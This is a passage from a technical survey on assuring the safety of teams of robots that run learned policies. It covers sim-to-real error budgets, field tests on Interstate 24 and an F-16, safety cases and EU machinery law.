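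One of the translations replaces exact numbers with floating-point numbers. The two versions can't always give identical results, so this step needs a separate analysis of the rounding error. For example, if the error in a stopping-distance calculation is at most 1 mm, the monitor can require an extra millimetre so that it never approves a gap the exact formula would reject. HELIX leaves the final translation into machine code to other projects.

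Both systems suit monitors and filters, which are usually much smaller than the policies they supervise.

### Which network is on the robot?

A guarantee applies to one version of the software, so an operator has to know that the robot is running that version. The operator can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. One of the R1's networks takes up about one megabyte, which a computer can hash in a fraction of a second. That hash covers only the network file, so engineers also need to hash the settings, the converted program and the middleware configuration.

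A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. In a signed build, the organisation's build system signs the finished program, and the robot won't start without a valid signature. This takes little effort, but it doesn't protect against a stolen key or a build system an attacker already controls. An old version with a known fault also has a valid signature, so the robot must also check the version number.

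Neither method shows how the weights were produced. An auditor can check this by repeating the full training run with the same data, code and random seed, but rounding makes an exact match difficult on different hardware. *TAO* (2025) notes that researchers have made training exactly repeatable across different processors by recording rounding decisions, but this slows training substantially and takes substantial engineering work. TAO's own method checks computations but allows small differences that rounding can explain. If two parties' results differ by more than that, it traces the dispute to a single operation.

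Cankaya avoids such tolerances by reproducing the rounding itself. The emulator runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of several types of graphics processor to the last bit. An auditor can use it to check which weights and software produced an output, but not how the weights were trained. The largest model Cankaya reports emulating completely is Qwen 3 4B, a language model with about four billion parameters.

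An auditor can save computing time by repeating only randomly chosen parts of a training run, starting from saved copies of the weights. If 100 of 1,000 parts are false, checking 20 has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one part is false, the same check misses it 98% of the time. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover the whole run without revealing the training data. Cankaya notes that such proofs require computations that always give the same result, and they usually take far more computing power than the original calculation.

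A training record can help rule out weights that someone chose to mislead a verifier, but it shows only where the weights came from. If a training run produced the cautious corridor policy described earlier, an auditor could repeat every step and obtain exactly the same weights, and the robots would still collide in about 60% of episodes.

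## Tests on physical robots and in the field

A robot can run exactly the verified program and still move differently from the model. Its brakes respond late, its sensors measure distances inaccurately, and people behave in ways the simulator didn't include. Engineers call this difference between simulated and physical behaviour the sim-to-real gap.

### Where the gap comes from

In the corridor model, two robots that each drive toward the other at 1 m/s and can each brake at 1 m/s² need a gap of 1.0 m to stop safely. If each robot's brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, this adds 0.4 m, like the message delay in the earlier example. If each robot's position estimate can also be wrong by 5 cm, the true gap may be 0.1 m smaller than the calculated one, so the robots need to apply their brakes at a calculated gap of 1.5 m. If they apply them at 1.0 m, as the model allows, they can collide at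 a closing speed of 1.4 m/s.

For two robots that each have speed v, braking rate a, delay τ and position error e, the required gap is

d = v²/a + 2vτ + 2e.

The table shows how much each of several faults would add to the original 1.0 m.

| Source | Change in the corridor | Extra gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator lag | both robots brake 0.2 s late | 0.40 |
| State estimation | each position is wrong by 5 cm | 0.10 |
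| Lost messages | position data is 0.3 s older than usual | 0.60 |
| Worn brakes or tyres | braking at 0.8 m/s² | 0.25 |
| Speed error | true speed is 1.05 m/s | 0.10 |

The delay from lost messages is plausible. If a robot sends its position ten times a second and each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, three or more in a row will be lost about once every two minutes.

With all five faults at once, the robots need 2.53 m. This is slightly more than the sum of the separate effects, because faster robots travel further during a delay and take longer to stop with weak brakes.

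Safety filters that intervene as little as possible tend to let a robot go right up to the limit their model allows. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, simulated one drone flying among obstacles with such a filter. At its closest, the drone was 0 to 1 mm outside the required clearance. On a physical drone, any delay or position error would reduce the safety margin that the engineer had included in that clearance.

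### Two arms lifting one part

Contact between objects is harder to describe with a formula. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (Luo, Chen and Liu, 2026) used MARL to train two UR5e industrial robot arms to lift a component together. Each arm's policy uses only that arm's joint angles and receives no message about the other arm's action. During training, an additional network estimates the other arm's action, and the algorithm uses this estimate to help evaluate actions. The researchers trained the policies in a simulator and then ran them on physical arms.

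Physical arms that pull too hard on the component could break it, while simulated arms may only lose their grip. Luo and colleagues therefore ended a training episode whenever the distance between the two grippers had changed by more than a set threshold. This makes the policies less likely to pull or squeeze, but it can't stop them from doing so after training. Enforcing the limit on the physical arms would require a run-time monitor that measures the same distance.

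The policies also made only four decisions a second in training, because a higher rate made learning less stable, whereas the physical system runs at 20 cycles a second. If a policy raises a joint's speed by 0.5 radians per second and the robot makes the whole change in one cycle of 0.05 seconds, the joint accelerates at 10 radians per second squared. Spreading the change over the policy's full quarter of a second reduces the acceleration to 2. Luo and colleagues warn that abrupt accelerations can make the arms oscillate. But with smoothed commands, each joint reaches its new speed later, so a proof that assumes immediate changes would no longer apply.

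### A hundred cars in traffic

Reinforcement learning has also been tested on public roads. In dense traffic, small changes in speed can grow from car to car into waves that force drivers further back to stop. In earlier experiments on a circular track, one controlled car smoothed out these waves among human-driven cars. The next test was meant to find out whether this would work in high-density motorway traffic, as Ameli, Work and colleagues (2024) explain in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*. According to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville and used 100 partly automated cars.

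The cars formed a fleet, but their policies were trained with a single-agent algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) simulated one automated car with 24 human-driven cars behind it. The lead car in the simulator replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24. The simulated drivers followed a standard model, with settings that let waves grow as they do in real traffic.

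On the road, a central program sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network, as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes. The cars did not communicate with each other. Some of the traffic data used to set the target speeds was about three minutes old. A car at 30 m/s covers 5.4 km in that time, which is most of the four-mile (6.4 km) test section.

Before the test, Jang and colleagues compared controllers in simulations in which 4% of the cars were automated. The deployed combination of two controllers, one for low speeds and one for high speeds, raised fuel economy from 37.9 miles per gallon to between 46.0 and 49.2 in a scenario with stop-and-go waves. At a bottleneck, fuel economy rose only from 33.6 to 34.6, and in free-flowing traffic it did not rise. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*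 (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) also reports simulated fuel savings of over 15% for recorded drives with many waves, again with 4% of the cars automated.

brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post from the University of California, Berkeley, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars in the road test. This evidence is second-hand and does not address the risk of a crash.

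The deployed policy chose the speed and following-distance settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control. That separate system then controlled the car's speed, so the policy did not operate the brakes directly.

An earlier version of the controller set the acceleration itself and had a simple override that braked at 3 m/s² if the car would reach the one ahead within six seconds. The calculation deliberately exaggerated the following car's speed, so the override triggered at a gap of 30 m when both cars were driving at 30 m/s.

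That distance is not always enough. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 75 m, while the follower, braking at 3 m/s², needs 150 m. Jang and colleagues describe the override as a soft constraint, used in simulation to improve training, and say the cars had many other failsafes on the road.

### Speed-limit signs trained as a team

A system on the same motorway does use MARL, although its agents are electronic speed-limit signs instead of vehicles. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a shared policy with eight simulated signs on a seven-mile stretch, then tested it with 34 signs on a simulated 17-mile stretch.

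Next, the policy received live traffic data before it controlled any signs. This kind of test can reveal missing data and implausible outputs, but it can't show how drivers will respond. On 8 March 2024, the policy took control of 67 signs, making a new decision for each one every 30 seconds.

Fixed rules constrain the network's choices. One rule keeps the limit on each sign at most 10 mph above the limit on the next sign down the road, so that drivers don't meet a sudden drop. The program enforces this rule by removing forbidden speeds from the network's options. Other rules keep the posted limit close to the actual traffic speed, apply the legal maximum, and remove isolated peaks, such as the 60 in 30, 60, 50.

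The program applies the 10 mph rule before the legal maximum, so the second step can undo the first. In principle, two neighbouring signs could both start at 70 mph and the legal maximum could then lower the second to 55, a drop of 15 mph. A proof about the first step alone would therefore not cover the posted limits. The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before posting them, which should catch such a case if the 10 mph rule is part of that check.

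Zhang and colleagues analysed 8.9 million decisions from the first seven weeks and report that the policy kept control "up to 98% of the time". That figure includes decisions in which the program had already removed some options, and it excludes ten signs with a lower legal maximum. Across all the signs, the policy kept control of 81% of westbound decisions and 87% of eastbound ones. Even with the ten signs excluded, it kept control of only 87% in the eastbound afternoon peak.

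These percentages measure how often the later rules changed a decision, not whether the roads became safer. The researchers planned to analyse safety and traffic flow once they had more data. They report no formal verification of the network, so the fixed rules and the final check provided the protection.

### A safety filter on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter on the VISTA, an F-16 fighter jet modified for experiments. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot gave the commands, so the flights tested the filter without a learned policy.

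The filter is of the backup type described earlier, and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The value h is the smallest safety margin along the flight predicted if the turn began immediately, including a check that the aircraft completes the turn. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

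Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has nearly full control. When βh is 0.7, the two commands have about equal weight. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes.

The researchers proved that this method keeps a model of the aircraft within its limits, provided the backup manoeuvre works as assumed. The model they used for the flights represents the aircraft as a single point, leaves out wind and describes the response to commands with a simple lag. They tuned the backup manoeuvre in simulation, with feedback from pilots.

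Five flights in September 2024 covered 14 test points. The pilot tried to fly past the limits, but the aircraft stayed within the set altitudes of 18,700 to 22,700 feet and inside the permitted airspace. In an earlier experiment, the same type of filter stopped a small drone flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual wall.

The aircraft did break one type of limit, on load factor, which is the force on the aircraft and pilot measured in multiples of gravity (g). It was supposed to stay between 0.2 and 4 g but went outside that range by fractions of a g. The researchers had limited only the commanded load factor. That would have been enough in their model, where the actual load factor approaches the command without passing it, but the real control system was more complicated and overshot. Singletary and colleagues still report a 100% success rate. They suggest stricter limits on the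 command or a more detailed model to prevent the overshoot.

The filter also made the aircraft bob when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Giving the backup more control would reduce the bobbing, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, so an independent repeat of the tests would be valuable. The flights involved no other aircraft, and the researchers leave collision avoidance between aircraft to future work.

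### Measuring the gap

The F-16's overshoot suggests a way to include the gap in a proof. Engineers can treat the difference between the simulator and the machine as a disturbance with a known maximum size:

x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t, with |w_t| ≤ w.

Here f is the simulator's prediction for the next state, and w_t is the error in that prediction. A verifier must show that the system stays safe for every disturbance up to w. If the largest overshoot were 0.3 g, for example, the filter could cap the command at 3.7 g to keep the aircraft within 4 g.

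Engineers have to estimate w from physical trials. If they measure the largest error in each of 59 randomly chosen trials, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future trials will stay within the largest value observed. This follows from the same sampling formula as before (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485). Errors could be larger in the remaining trials, so a proof that uses this value as w no longer covers every case.

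Small errors can also build up. Suppose the controller reduces an existing deviation to a fraction L of its size in each step, while the disturbance adds up to w. After T steps, the deviation from the simulated path is at most

w(1 − Lᵀ)/(1 − L).

With L = 0.9 and w = 1 mm, the deviation never exceeds 10 mm. If L is greater than 1, deviations grow, and the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

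In conformance testing, engineers give the simulator and the robot the same inputs, record both paths, and compare the complete runs. The two runs conform with tolerances τ and ε if, for every moment in either run, the other run has a moment at most τ seconds earlier or later at which the positions differ by at most ε. The time tolerance keeps a short delay from being counted as a large position error. For example, a robot that follows the simulated path perfectly at 1 m/s but 0.2 seconds late is 0.2 m behind its simulated position.

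The satisfaction margin, which Wan and colleagues describe as the distance between a run and a violation, connects the result to a specification. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from a wall and comes no closer than 0.5 m in simulation, which gives a margin of 0.2 m. If the physical robot stays within 0.1 m of the simulated path, its margin is at least 0.1 m. However, the measured tolerance applies only to the inputs that engineers tested.

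Jang and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind from before the 100-car test. Researchers drove four cars with learned controllers on Interstate 24, then used the simulator to replay the recorded paths of these cars and the cars ahead of them. They concluded that the gap between simulation and road was small. A four-car test can show whether the simulator roughly reproduces ordinary following behaviour, but it provides little evidence about rare emergencies.

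Another approach is to compare the range of situations a policy encounters. Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of values has to move to match another. Suppose three simulated robots stop after 50, 51 and 52 cm and three physical robots stop after 54, 56 and 58 cm. Matching them in order gives differences of 4, 5 and 6 cm, so the Wasserstein distance is 5 cm.

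The traffic researchers took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulations and ten days of real traffic. The real days varied more than the simulations, which closely resembled each other. The distance between simulated and real observations was larger than the distance within either group. The researchers describe the policy as robust to this mismatch because the rules seldom overrode it, but infrequent overrides don't show that its decisions remained good.

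The Wasserstein distance can bound the change in the average of a quantity that varies smoothly, such as braking distance, but not the change in collision rate, since moving a robot by a millimetre can turn a near miss into a crash. It also compares what the agents observe rather than how the world responds to their actions.

### Combining simulated and physical runs

Engineers can also use many cheap simulations to get more from a few physical runs. They simulate each of n physical runs under the same conditions, then simulate a much larger number N of other runs. If Y is the physical result, such as the time to cross the corridor, and X is the simulated result, they estimate the physical average as

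mean of Y over n runs − c × (mean of X over n runs − mean of X over N runs).

The correction removes some of the chance error from the choice of physical runs. If the n simulated runs happened to be unusually fast, the physical ones probably were too. With many simulations and the best value of c, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. At a correlation of 0.9, 30 physical runs give as precise an average as 158 would without the correction, but at 0.5 they are only as precise as 40.

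This works much less well for rare failures. Wan and colleagues call it "outcome preservation" when a simulated run ends in the same success or failure as the physical run would. The physical failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which runs succeed in simulation but fail physically. If the simulated failure rate is 0.2%, engineers who want to show that the physical rate is at most 1% need to show that such mismatches happen in at most 0.8% of runs. At 95% confidence, that takes 373 paired runs without a mismatch, while testing the physical robots directly takes 299 runs without a failure. For a bound of this kind, the simulator saves no physical testing unless engineers make further assumptions about its errors.

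### From one robot to a team

A gap between simulation and reality measured on one robot doesn't transfer directly to a team. Suppose each corridor robot stays within 0.1 m of its simulated path but can be up to 0.2 seconds early or late. Only the 0.1 m matters when one robot passes a wall, but timing also matters when two robots drive towards each other. If each moves at 1 m/s, the position errors can reduce their separation by 0.2 m and the timing errors by another 0.4 m. The simulated runs would therefore need a margin of 0.6 m.

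Robots also react to each other's errors. Suppose a robot alone reduces its deviation to 90% of its previous value in each step, as in the earlier example, and picks up at most 1 mm of new error. In a team, it also moves by up to 5% of each teammate's deviation, because it responds to where it sees the teammate. Each additional robot raises the effective L by 0.05.

| Robots | Effective L | Largest deviation after 50 steps |
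|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10 mm |
| 2 | 0.95 | 18 mm |
| 3 | 1.00 | 50 mm |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.16 m |

These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may partly cancel out. Still, the same robot with the same measured error can be accurate in a pair and unreliable in a team of five. Similarly, in stop-and-go traffic, each driver may follow the car ahead without difficulty while the changes in speed grow along the line.

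Some physical effects occur only when robots work in a group. One drone pushes down air that disturbs another drone below it, and two arms holding the same rigid component push against each other through that component. Tests on one robot can't measure these effects, so engineers also need to test the full team, including when the robots are closest together.

### What a limited number of trials can show

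Physical tests can reveal faults that nobody included in the model, but passing them provides little evidence about rare failures. If 30 independent runs produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bounds assume that engineers choose the runs at random from the conditions the robots will meet. The F-16 researchers chose their 14 test points by hand, so even the 19% bound doesn't apply to ordinary flying. Curcio and colleagues also chose the test points for their cartpole trials by hand. As with the error margins for teams, each run counts once, however many robots take part.

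At two minutes per run, 2,995 runs take about 100 hours, and the robots' tyres and batteries may wear during that time. Engineers also need to decide in advance how to count runs that a supervisor stops with the emergency button, because leaving them all out may remove the failures the test was meant to find.

Systems in regular service produce far more data. The 100 motorway cars drove 22,752 miles in five days. Even if they had no crashes, the 95% upper bound on their crash rate would be one per 7,600 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at that rate would have about three crashes every two years.

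The number of decisions can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The speed-limit signs made their 8.9 million decisions over 48 days, and on each day all the signs responded to the same weather and much of the same traffic. If each day counts as one independent observation, 48 days without a certain type of failure would only show that it happens on at most about 6% of days.

Data from robots in service also reflects the work of any people who step in. Wan and colleagues describe Sirius-Fleet, a system that predicts failures in a deployed robot fleet so that a person can take over in time. A low failure rate in such a fleet applies to the robots and their supervisors together, so it would not carry over to a fleet with fewer supervisors.

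## Combining the evidence into a safety case

No single proof, simulation or physical test covers everything between a specification and a working fleet. Engineers therefore combine the results in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and location. The argument divides a top-level claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also lists the assumptions behind the evidence, so that readers who disagree can identify the step they dispute.

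### A case for the corridor

Suppose the two corridor robots exchange their positions by radio and use a safety filter. A mission is one delivery trip by each robot, during which they meet once in the corridor. The top claim is that the robots collide in at most 1% of missions in this building with this software release.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The specification rules out every kind of collision between the robots | Expert review, and example collisions that the formula must reject | Reviewers have thought of every kind |
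| In the model, the robots collide in at most 0.3% of missions while position errors and message delays stay within set limits | Model checking or a statistical test of the whole team | The model includes everything that affects a collision |
| The physical robots move as the model allows | Tests of brakes, motors and timing | Floor and tyres stay as they were in the tests |
| The robots run the program that engineers checked | File hashes, and a comparison of the program with the network | Nobody changes the files or settings afterwards |
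| Position errors and message delays rarely exceed the limits | Logs from physical missions, and run-time monitors | Future missions resemble the logged ones |

Engineers can express the first sub-claim in signal temporal logic, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as an extension of linear temporal logic to real-valued signals in continuous time. The formula □[0,T] (gap ≥ 0.1 m) requires at least 10 cm between the robots' bodies at every moment of a mission of length T, so it also rules out robots swapping places between two steps. Contracts between the robots could divide the second sub-claim further.

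Each sub-claim has to establish exactly what the others assume. Suppose the model allows position errors of up to 5 cm, and the average error in the logs is 3 cm. That average doesn't support the model's limit, because errors of 10 cm could still be common. The safety case needs to state how often the logged error exceeds 5 cm.

Engineers can also count the same evidence twice. A model checker and 10,000 simulated missions may both rely on the same description of the sensors. If that description leaves out the effect of low sun, both results are wrong for the same reason. The simulations still help to catch programming errors in the model checking.

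The top claim covers only collisions between the two robots. The argument needs separate branches for injuries to people and for the claim that the parcels arrive.

### The error budget

Let C be the event that the robots collide during a mission, and F the event that at least one assumption fails. Every collision happens either while all the assumptions hold or while at least one is false, so

P(C) = P(C and not F) + P(C and F) ≤ P(C | not F) + P(F).

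P(C | not F) is the probability of a collision given that the assumptions hold. If an assumption can fail only through a message delay beyond the limit (M) or a position error beyond the limit (L), the union bound gives P(F) ≤ P(M) + P(L).

Suppose the verified collision probability is 0.3%, messages exceed their limit in 0.1% of missions, and position errors exceed theirs in 0.5%. These add up to an upper bound of 0.9% on the probability of a collision per mission. A fleet that runs 500 missions a day could therefore average up to 4.5 missions with a collision per day.

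The table compares ways of lowering the total.

| Change | Verified collisions | Late messages | Position errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Verified bound ten times lower | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.63% |
| Proof that no collision is possible | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Position errors exceed the limit a fifth as often | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Better localisation, the robots' estimate of their positions, would help more than even a perfect proof. Engineers could also raise the limit on position error from 5 to 10 cm, which the robots would exceed less often. The filter would then have to keep the robots another 10 cm apart, and engineers would have to verify the 0.3% again for the larger errors.

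The bound is conservative because it treats every failed assumption as a collision. In practice, a robot that loses track of its position may be alone in the corridor or may stop in time. Engineers can measure how often this failure causes a collision by deliberately disturbing the position estimate. If 44 such trials produce no collisions, they can say with 99% confidence that at most 10% of these failures cause a collision. The position term then falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the total bound falls to 0.45%. This calculation requires the disturbances to be a random sample of those that occur in the building.

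The chances of sampling error also add up. If engineers bound each of the three original terms with 99% confidence, they can be at least 97% confident that all three bounds are correct.

An error budget can require more testing than a direct physical test. To support the 0.1% allowance for messages at 99% confidence, engineers need 4,603 missions in which no message exceeds the limit. The 0.5% allowance for position errors requires 919 missions in which no error exceeds its limit. A direct physical test of the 1% claim requires only 459 missions without a collision. But engineers have to repeat the direct test whenever they retrain a policy, while the logs of messages and positions often remain useful. They can also collect these logs while a supervisor keeps the robots apart.

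The calculation includes only the assumptions on the list. Suppose a cleaner's trolley blocks the alcove in 0.4% of missions, and the robots always collide when it does. If nobody thought of the trolley, the true collision rate could be as high as 1.3% even though every number in the budget is correct. Engineers can look for such omissions in reports of near misses, but they can't calculate how many remain.

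### What to check after a change

A safety case applies to one version of the system, so after a change, engineers have to find every sub-claim that depended on the old version.

| Change | Checks to repeat | Results that usually remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining one policy | All checks of that network and all tests of the team | Filter proof, brake tests, position and message logs |
| Updating a library or middleware | Program comparison, timing tests, file hashes | Proofs about the network in exact arithmetic |
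| Adding a third robot | Team simulations, physical team tests, message logs | Checks of a single decision by each network |
| Moving to a new building | Task model, starting positions, brake tests, position and message logs | Network proofs whose input ranges cover the new building |

After retraining A's policy, engineers have to repeat the team test with every partner policy that A may meet in the building.

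Adding robots is easier if the argument doesn't depend on their number. The right-of-way rules for the corridor depend only on whether places are empty, and every collision involves two robots, so the proof that the robots can't collide still holds for three or more, as long as they all follow the rules and move in step. The robots are more likely to block each other, though, because the alcove holds only one.

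Evidence can also go out of date even when nobody changes the system. If a lamp fails and the share of missions with position errors over the limit rises from 0.5% to 1%, a fleet with 500 missions a day will record about 35 cases a week instead of 17 or 18. Someone who reads the logs every week would probably notice, and could slow the robots down until the lamp works again.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that training a policy first and verifying it afterwards works poorly in environments that keep changing. Delgrange proposes that an agent learn a model of its surroundings and an estimate of the model's error, while a verifier rechecks the specification as both change. For example, a delivery robot trained in a main corridor might find a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has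 never met the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it.

Delgrange suggests building on safe policy improvement. This method keeps every model that is consistent with the data so far, and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one in all of them. The guarantee is only relative to the old policy, so if that policy was dangerous, the new one could be too. According to Delgrange, these methods need extensive data and don't scale to general environments. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

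### What the law and standards require

The main European Union law for the corridor robots will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes cars, most aircraft, and machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it would not cover most of the physical tests described earlier. The details below come from the May 2026 version, before amendments in July.

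The regulation treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole towards the same end. The manufacturer's risk assessment must then include the risks from their interactions. Two robots that take orders from a central dispatcher probably fit this description. It is less clear whether robots fit it if each follows its own learned policy and they have no common controller.

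Most of the safety requirements concern hazards and give no permitted collision rate. For example, a failure of wireless control must not lead to a hazardous situation. An allowance of 0.1% for late messages doesn't meet this requirement by itself, so the robots should also slow down or stop when messages stop arriving. Under the regulation, if an objective can't be met with current technology, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

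Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space. They must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep it for a year.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. Intertek (2025), a testing company, writes that the regulation doesn't define this term and that it may cover more than many technologists assume. It is therefore unclear whether the rule covers a network whose weights are fixed after training. A manufacturer could avoid the question by using the learned policy to choose routes and a conventional device to stop the robot before a collision.

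The required technical documents include design calculations, test results and, where safety depends on sensor data, a description of how the manufacturer developed and validated the system. The list doesn't mention formal proofs, and the regulation gives them no special status, but a manufacturer could probably submit one as a design calculation.

The legal rules on later changes don't depend on whether a change invalidates the technical evidence. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. But a change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls or new measures for stability or strength. Retraining that the manufacturer planned doesn't count, even if it invalidates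 every statistical result about the team.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational safety, machinery no longer falls under the AI Act's technical obligations. Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the resulting gap, claiming that the Machinery Regulation currently has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation does have rules on self-evolving behaviour, but these are much narrower than the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data governance. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add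 AI-specific safeguards to the regulation.

Manufacturers who follow an officially recognised European standard can presume they meet the requirements it covers. Until such standards are available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards. To avoid liability, they should also consider the state of science and technology.

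Other standards deal with parts of the problem. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robot arms and sets requirements for safety functions such as stopping and limiting speed. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case and leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer, so a formal proof could support a sub-claim. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning lists formal methods as a possible way to verify a trained model, but leaves reinforcement learning to later guidance. None of these documents sets out how to accept a proof about a team of learned policies.

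### Can anyone guarantee physical behaviour?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using this kind of argument for AI systems in general. The argument would have three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model. The corridor case has the same structure, but the proposal extends to much harder problems, including machines that synthesise DNA.

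A proof doesn't need an exact model, only one that is cautious enough. For example, a filter designed for a deceleration of 0.6 m/s² is safe on every floor where the robots brake at least that well, so nobody has to predict the exact friction. Engineers can also measure how often the robots brake less well than assumed and add that to the error budget.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling drugs. The speaker also describes a network that had learned to add numbers. Researchers used an automated method to turn it into a Python program, then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example, and the proof needs no model of the physical world, which is the part that critics doubt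 most.

Critics reply that a proof can't show what its model leaves out. Measured errors don't solve this, because they describe only the conditions in which someone measured them. For example, brake tests on a dry floor give no bound for an oily one. The problem is worse if someone wants the system to fail, since an attacker can choose an untested condition, which makes random tests little use for estimating the risk.

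The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, applies this objection to biology, arguing that guarantees about biological harm would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" given how much scientists don't yet understand about human DNA and RNA. The speaker broadly supports formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. The argument is strong against proofs about new viruses but weaker against a proof about two robots in a corridor.

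The disagreement is about how much a model leaves out and whether anyone can keep that amount small. In a closed workplace, engineers can make the surroundings fit the model by fencing off the corridor, keeping the lighting constant, inspecting the floor and limiting the number of robots. Robots can also usually stop safely there. On an open street, nobody knows in advance how many people and vehicles will appear or what they will do, and a vehicle that stops suddenly may cause a crash.

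A model can be wrong even in a controlled setting. The F-16 in the filter tests flew in reserved airspace with no other aircraft involved, but it exceeded its load limits because its control system behaved differently from the model.

Lower claimed collision rates are also harder to support by testing. If the corridor robots collided in 2% of missions instead of the claimed 1%, a fleet running 500 missions a day would have about ten collisions a day, and the operator would soon know that the claim was false. To support a claim of one collision in a million missions by testing alone, the same fleet would need about 25 years without a collision, with no change to the robots, the software or the building.
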